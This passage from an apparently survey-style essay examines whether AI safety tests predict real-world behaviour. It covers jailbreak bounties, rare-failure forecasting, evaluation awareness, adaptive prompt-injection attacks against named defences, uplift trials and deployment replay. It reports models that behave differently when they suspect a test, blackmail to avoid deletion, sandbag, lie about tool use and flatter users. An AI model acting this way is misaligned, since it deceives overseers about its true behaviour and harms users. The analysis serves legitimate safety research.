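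The bounty and the demonstration also used different systems. The bounty's prototype was so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. By the time of the demonstration, Anthropic had developed a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the demonstration apparently used the newer kind. A filter that blocks nearly half of all traffic is hard to get past, but few customers would want it, so the bounty's clean result can't be applied to a product people would use.

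The rules also differed. The demonstration had an automatic grader, so people could quickly check whether an answer had passed. Bounty participants usually got one round of feedback and one retry. They could also earn money for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had less reason to keep looking for better ones.

Even the bounty's count of zero universal jailbreaks depends on what counts as one. One report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifier itself had worked. That makes sense in a test of the classifier, but an attacker could exploit a programming error as well as a classifier failure.

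*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's later tests of newer classifiers. It defines a serious flaw as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such flaws in 695,000 queries to an older system and one in 198,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by almost three-quarters, but if both systems were equally strong, chance alone would favour the new one by at least this much about 15% of the time.

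Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. This limit is looser than the old prototype's because testers spent fewer hours on the new system, even though the new system may well be stronger.

The best evidence that a clean result covers only attacks like those tried comes from a system Anthropic tested in between. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some universal jailbreaks, after substantial effort and with automated tools. More hours from the bounty participants would have lowered the calculated limit without testing those experts' methods.

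Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic now continuously seeks universal jailbreaks in its released models. This could accumulate many more hours of testing than a single campaign, but those hours can be added together only while the system stays the same. The count should restart after a large change to the filters or the model.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each conversation failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more out of a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce a dangerous answer, which it calls the query's elicitation probability. A language model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses today may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt.

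Their method has five steps:

1. Take a sample of queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*. This can mean sampling many answers, or calculating directly how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
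4. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are, so that the top score in 1,000 counts as a one-in-1,000 event. Draw the best straight line through the points.
5. Extend the line to a rarer event, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies maximums, such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of a few simple patterns.

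An invented example shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −4 and −3. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a quarter.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer |
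|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | About 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | About 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.27 | About 1 in 18 |

Even if a developer sees no harmful answers in 1,000 test conversations, some users may eventually find queries that produce them fairly often. The overall risk can also be high when no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 independent queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will.

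Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using 100,000 automatically written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The figure was 86% in the case they highlight, forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

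The average error was much larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very bad. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

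The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as in the sample, because larger checks would have been too expensive. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means forecasting for a million times as many, which they think could work but nobody has checked.

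*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail if the line does not stay straight well beyond the data, or if the sample leaves out the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. In one of the paper's experiments, models had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts used an especially strong attack. By the formula at the start of this section, a sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A forecast made from a sample with none of them reflects only the ordinary attacks and misses the failures that the strong attack would cause.

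They designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real conversations. Using toxic prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, they forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make a model begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. An offensive word is less harmful than weapon-making instructions, and the models were small, but the prompts were far more natural than those in Jones and colleagues' tests.

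*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) had more encouraging results. It randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 harmful queries to a sample and the rest to a simulated release, and its forecasts for the release were reliable. But the queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 questions, so most questions probably appeared in both the sample and the release. The release was also only about twice the size of the sample. These two features made forecasting much easier than it would be for a real product.

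Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. The method worked on models far smaller than frontier ones. A developer would also need examples of the rare attacks to train on, which are difficult to get if nobody has thought of those attacks yet.

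### Estimating the flaws nobody found

If two teams test the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives a clue about how much both missed. Ecologists have long used this idea to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its own 30 flaws should be about 30% of the total, so the model has about 100:

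*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The teams found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is too low when the testers are alike. Suppose both teams learned the same tricks from the same websites, and 20 flaws appear on both lists instead of 12. The formula now gives a total of 60 flaws, with only ten still to be found. The overlap is large because both teams searched the same places, but it can be mistaken for a sign of thorough testing. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes the same problem in an early attempt to measure the web by comparing search engines. The engines tended to find the same pages, so the researchers treated their estimate as a minimum.

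The same thing happens with unrelated teams if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 4% chance of finding each hard one. Each team will find about 42 flaws, and about 32 will be on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 55 flaws in total. Since the teams have found 52 between them, they will think they have missed three, when they have missed 48.

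The estimate can also be too high. If a developer asks one team to test chemistry and the other to test hacking, the teams will share few findings however thorough they are. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a similar example from two searches for citations in mathematical texts. One looked for labels and the other for names, but authors mostly used only one of these, so the overlap was misleadingly small. False findings also raise the estimate, as does counting two wordings of one jailbreak as separate flaws.

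The estimate is unstable when the teams have few flaws in common. If teams that found 40 and 30 flaws share only one, the estimate is 1,200, and if they share none, the formula divides by zero. A common correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one at the end. It gives about 635 for one shared flaw and 1,270 for none, which is still too big a difference to depend on a single finding.

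Software engineers have used the overlap method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to synthetic data to estimate how many of AI agents' actions are missing from logs. The paper also cites a study of security audits that language models carried out on web applications. The method is harder to apply to red-teaming a model, because testers would first have to agree on what makes two jailbreaks the same flaw.

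The number of undiscovered flaws is also a poor measure of the danger to users, because one flaw that affects a common question can do more harm than 100 that nobody encounters. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) therefore estimates how likely a user is to encounter an undiscovered flaw. It counts the flaws that appear exactly once in a random sample of real use and divides by the size of the sample. If eight flaws each appear once in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new flaw is about 8 in 10,000.

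On average, this estimate is at least as high as the true chance, and simulations with made-up software bugs confirmed this. But the sample has to come from ordinary users, so a list of red-teamers' findings can't be used. If all 10,000 conversations are clean, the estimate is zero, which is clearly too optimistic. In that case the developer is better off using the rule of three, which allows for 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

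## Experiments: how models and attackers behave differently under test

Even a large sample can mislead if the test differs from real use in a way that changes the result. Experiments have examined three such differences. A model may recognise a test, attackers may adapt to a defence after its designers have finished testing it, and a dangerous answer may not help anyone cause harm.

### How well models recognise a test

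In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models which came from tests and which from real use. The top scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The score differs from the share of transcripts a model classifies correctly, which also depends on the cutoff for calling a transcript a test.

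A rough calculation shows how much this could distort a safety test. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies a conversation as real use, and it mistakes tests for real use as often as the reverse. If its estimates of how likely it is to be in a test follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use, a score of 0.83 means that it classifies about 75% of conversations correctly. It would misbehave in 25% of tests and 75% of real conversations, so testers would measure a third of the true rate. At a score of 0.95, the figures would be about 12% and 88%, and testers would measure a seventh of the true rate. In both cases they would detect the misbehaviour but badly underestimate how common it is. A model that misbehaved only when it was almost certain that it was not being tested would be much harder to detect.

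Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 746 transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several versions old, so current models probably do better.

They also found two weaknesses in the earlier method. Needham's team had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for how well they worked on GPT-4.1. Choosing the best questions for each model raised scores by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which AI had taken part in the real conversations. All the models judged Claude Opus 4.5's conversations to be the most like real use, so some of what looks like evaluation awareness may be recognition of a writing style.

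Asking a model whether it is being tested makes it consider a possibility it might otherwise have ignored. Li and colleagues therefore treat their score as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests without being asked, although this assumes that models answer honestly.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at AISI (2026) looked for signs that models recognised a test without asking them. They searched what the models wrote while working on simulated AI research. When allowed to reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

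A model can also notice a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic searches the model's internal activity for signs that it has. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that the company found such signs in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This comparison is useful because nobody prompted the model to think about tests.

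A newer measure is the share of transcripts from an automated audit in which an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% figure is more worrying than a count of recognition alone, but it depends on the judge's interpretation. It also doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. LessWrong contributor cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

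### What a model does after noticing

To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change only whether the model recognises the test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers removed this recognition from a model's reasoning. The model then acted covertly more often, which is fairly direct evidence that recognising the test had made it look safer than it was.

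OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests.

Researchers can also steer a model by turning a pattern of its internal activity up or down. Anthropic turned down patterns linked to test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide to that model's system card, the model then cooperated more with misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

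Steering experiments are hard to interpret, however. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that the pattern researchers suppress may overlap with the one behind refusals. The model could then refuse less often whether or not it had noticed a test. The Mythos Preview result fits this explanation, because helping with misuse is what refusals normally prevent. Researchers could check by steering the model on harmful requests where it shows no sign of suspecting a test. If refusals fall there too, test awareness can't be the whole explanation.

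Telling a model what situation it is in may work better than steering it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a specially trained model that puts a marker in its output more often when it takes a situation for a test. Telling the model that it was not in a test brought the marker close to zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, since developers can test a deployed model too. Steering also worked less well than instructions. These results can help researchers choose between the two methods, but they don't establish how strongly ordinary models react to tests, because this model was trained to react.

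Models can also behave worse when they notice a test. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes tests of Gemini in artificial settings. In one, Gemini had to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, although some data was missing. In another, it could avoid deletion by blackmailing an employee. When Gemini's reasoning clearly treated the setting as artificial, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

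The kind of test Gemini thought it was in seemed to matter more. It behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought the setting was a puzzle or a role-play. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. Qwen complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

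Google DeepMind says its results don't prove that these beliefs caused the behaviour. Still, the results undermine the common assumption that a model will misbehave at least as often in real use as it does in a test. Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. But a model that breaks rules whenever it thinks it is in a game can still do real damage, as happened when Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

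A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

### More realistic tests

Testers can make their tests harder for models to recognise. Souly and colleagues built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by studying its tools and the messages it sends. Another AI played the user and supplied the results of the model's actions. The researchers took summaries of tasks that AISI staff had given Claude Code, ran them in the imitation, and asked models to tell the resulting sessions from the real ones. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

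The imitation was less convincing when the task itself was suspicious. In the main tests, a model had to help with safety research at an AI company and had chances to sabotage it. Every model that compared these tests with the real sessions judged the tests to be more test-like.

Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion need not invalidate a test. The model might be equally suspicious if given the same high-stakes task in real use, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour. This is the best reply to the problem of evaluation awareness, and it makes sense for tasks that AI companies might really assign, such as monitoring another model. It is less convincing for a scenario in which a locked-in executive with a secret affair is about to delete the AI, because few real users will give a model anything similar.

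The AISI study can't show whether more realism changes behaviour, because the researchers found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models they tested. An AI grader flagged some cases, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. A better experiment would test a model already known to misbehave, using the same temptation in a crude setting and a realistic one. Testers can also avoid many clues that a test is artificial by starting from real user conversations.

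### Attackers who adapt

Replaying attacks that worked on older systems is an easy way to test a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared such fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change in response to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

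The table shows an automated attacker's success rates at hijacking an AI agent with no defence and with each of six of these defences. The adaptive attacker could make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
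| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer using only this test might have concluded that the model needed no protection. The test also couldn't distinguish a useful defence from a useless one. Adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time with no defence. Spotlighting lowered that rate to 47%, while PromptGuard made no difference.

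PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people and a top prize of $8,000. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both the contestants and the automated attacker attempted. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours people because many of them could try each combination, while the automated attacker had only one run at each.

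Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, only about two more combinations than the automated attacker, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker. The contest therefore supports using a large group of people, but is weak evidence that a typical expert beats a machine. Automated attackers have also had more than a year to improve since then.

Fixed attacks usually make a system look safer than it is. External red-teamers avoid some of this error because they adapt as they work. But when a developer turns their findings into repeatable tests, as OpenAI does, the attacks become fixed again. Attackers can also keep adapting after the red-teaming campaign ends, for as long as the product exists.

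Defenders of simpler tests can reply that an adaptive attacker in a laboratory is unrealistically strong. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and in some experiments the attacker could see how confident a filter was. A real attacker may lack both that computing power and that information, and may lose an account after a few suspicious attempts. The researchers accept that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks. A 90% success rate in the laboratory could therefore overstate a product's risk from everyday abuse.

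This reply is weaker when one success could be disastrous. Keeping the defence secret may not help much either. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% with it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that attacks can prove a defence is weak but never that it is strong.

### From a dangerous answer to a dangerous ability

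In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears. Reports of these exercises rarely show whether a person could act on the content or could have done as well with a search engine.

Testers have practical reasons to stop there. One bad answer is enough to show that a safeguard failed, and a developer can start fixing it at once. Testers also can't ethically ask people to build a weapon, so any experiment has to use a safer task, and performance on that task may poorly predict performance on the dangerous one.

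Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools allow. A study would compare people using ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main result is a ratio:

*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and 2 means it doubled performance. If nobody can do the task without AI but some people can with it, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people a new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. The results for the AI alone show whether people added anything or just passed on its answers.

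Many earlier uplift studies were small or lacked a proper control group, and their results can vary from one study to the next. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues reports an uplift ratio of 2.1 for the study in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card, which tested drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. A later Anthropic study using the same kind of task found a ratio of 1.5 for that model, which was not statistically significant.

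### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in a real laboratory. In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off.

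Participants had eight weeks, with a four-hour session each weekday, to complete tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone and had to find out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
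| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers combined results from all tasks and estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI probably gave modest help, but few people in either group finished.

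In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected much more, predicting that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that are hard to explain in text. The models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. A red-teamer who saw only a fluent, detailed answer could easily have overestimated the danger.

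The trial is still weak evidence of safety. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. They also recommend testing directly whether the effect is small enough to accept, instead of treating a non-significant difference as reassuring.

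Low success rates also make an infinite ratio an unreliable warning. If 6.6% of novices can complete a task without AI, there is about an even chance that nobody in a control group of ten will complete it. One success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite and look like a completely new ability.

The trial also used old models and mostly undergraduate participants, so it can't show what a trained biologist could do with a current model. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it was not certain of this.

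Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict uplift for each new model, then running human trials when the predicted uplift is high. This would be much faster than starting an eight-week trial for every release. But in the novice trial, models with strong benchmark scores didn't produce large gains in the laboratory, so researchers would first need many human trials to make the predictions reliable.

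Tests of persuasion have a similar problem. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored in a range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Real people might be easier or harder to persuade than simulated ones.

Judging a model only by its outputs can also make it look safer than it is. GAO's covert tests raised the possibility that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a viable attack plan. A tester who grades each answer separately would miss this, but an uplift study could detect it.

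The best argument for output testing is that it lets developers act sooner. A company can block an answer within days, while waiting for a trial to measure how useful the answer is could leave people exposed for months. Some failures also cause harm without anyone acting on the output, as when a model produces a sexual image of a child or an agent deletes a company's records.

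## Observations of deployed models: do test results hold after release

The most direct way to check a safety test is to predict how often a model will misbehave after release, then count how often it does. Few people can do this, because it requires access to both the unreleased model and users' later conversations with it. OpenAI, which has both, wrote about the idea in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations", and in June 2026 it published a study covering four models in its GPT-5 series.

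### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with real ChatGPT conversations between users and an older model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. An AI grader then measures the share of replies that contain each of 20 known kinds, and these rates become the forecast. After the release, the same grader measures the same rates in real conversations.

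Replaying real conversations avoids two weaknesses of red-team results. The requests come from users, in roughly their original proportions, and contain little that would identify them as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to its 5.4% rate for real ones.

The main trial was on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The table shows three of the better forecasts and three of the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

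| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools roughly tripled, almost exactly as forecast. The last three forecasts were below the old rates, but the actual rates rose. The worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

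Errors this large were unusual. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues blame most of the large errors on differences between the test set-up and the real product. They estimate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold if the test had copied the product perfectly. If they are right, better engineering could fix much of the problem, but they haven't yet shown this on a new release.

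For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts did only about as well overall as the much simpler method of assuming that every rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2. The forecasts were more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes because those matter most to a developer. But a developer can't trust the forecasts only in those cases, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

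A developer could instead act whenever replay predicts a large change. In eight of the 20 categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight, which is somewhat helpful but not enough to base a release decision on.

The team also didn't make these forecasts entirely before the release. It registered a first set on 6 March, then made the replays more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table uses the second set; the first did no better than assuming nothing would change.

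### What replay leaves out

The same AI grader scores both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses some kind of deception, it will probably do so both before and after release, so the two rates could match while both are wrong. The conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excludes business accounts, software built on the API, and conversations with attached files.

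Rare failures are a bigger gap. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Such behaviour could still occur up to 5,000 times in a billion messages. For a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, the limit is about once in 35,000 replies, which assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. Old conversations also can't contain attacks that people will invent for the new model. OpenAI presents replay as an addition to red-teaming.

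When the team later ran the audit on replayed conversations, it found calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before that release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common by the study's standards, and this one success is not much evidence of how well the audit finds other behaviours.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions can change files or send messages. To replay about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. It gave that model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. An AI judge shown one real and one imitated session could then identify the real one no better than chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it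 had in real use. The study also forecasts how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave but does not report the actual rates, so it is still unclear whether replay can predict how a new agent will behave.

### Difficult prompts as a guide to ordinary use

Almost nobody has published a red-team result together with the rate of the same failure after release. Another comparison by Williams and colleagues comes closest. OpenAI's system cards report scores on "Challenging Prompts", which are real user messages that OpenAI chose because they made earlier models misbehave. This makes them similar to the repeatable tests that developers build from red-teamers' findings.

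Scores on the difficult prompts moved in the same direction as the rate in real use in 16 of 27 cases, which covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. Replay got the direction right in 20 of the 27. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts got the direction right in 7 of 13 cases and replay in 12.

The count of 7 in 13 slightly understates how well the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change. Three of the six misses concern extremist content, where the published failure rate was zero for every model, so the scores indicated no direction. The difficult prompts were right in seven of the other ten cases. But the zeros are also a problem, because the test showed no change even though extremist content, while still rare, was more than five times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2.

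Some test scores moved in the opposite direction from failure rates in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts. The researchers used the records of earlier models to convert this score into an expected rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies in real use, but the actual rate was 11.4.

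Difficult prompts can still show how a model responds to requests that are likely to cause trouble. The comparison covers only one company, and the prompts came from ordinary users, so red-teamers' prompts might predict real use better or worse. For now, a developer that fixes a red-team finding and sees its test score improve has only weak grounds to expect less of that harm in everyday use.

### What outsiders can repeat

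Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

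Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning, which the grader uses to detect lies. When the grader could not see this reasoning, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

These results are surprisingly good for old chats with much weaker models. However, the chats came from people using OpenAI's models, so they may be less useful for forecasting how other developers' models behave. Outsiders also have no way to check a forecast. OpenAI could calculate the errors in the WildChat forecasts only because it had the real rates.

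### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers sometimes release a model even though testers have noticed something wrong with it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

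The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests generally looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

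The software developer Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI trusted its metrics over its testers. That is fair, but the testing was also poor. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests required for a launch measured it. The A/B test was also nearly circular, because it used the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that OpenAI had partly trained the update on. A model that has learned to please users will get good ratings whether or not it is good for them.

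It is harder to judge how much weight the testers' doubts deserved. A vague complaint is a good reason to stop an update if testers feel uneasy about one update in 20, but a poor reason if they feel uneasy about half of them. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine. But nothing in the account suggests the update was urgent, so OpenAI could have spent another week finding out what was bothering the testers.

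The testers were OpenAI's own staff, so the episode is only indirect evidence about external red-teaming. OpenAI used outside red-teamers for frontier models and risky new features, and an update to a year-old model may not have met those criteria. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even when quantitative results are good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, which it had not done with this one.

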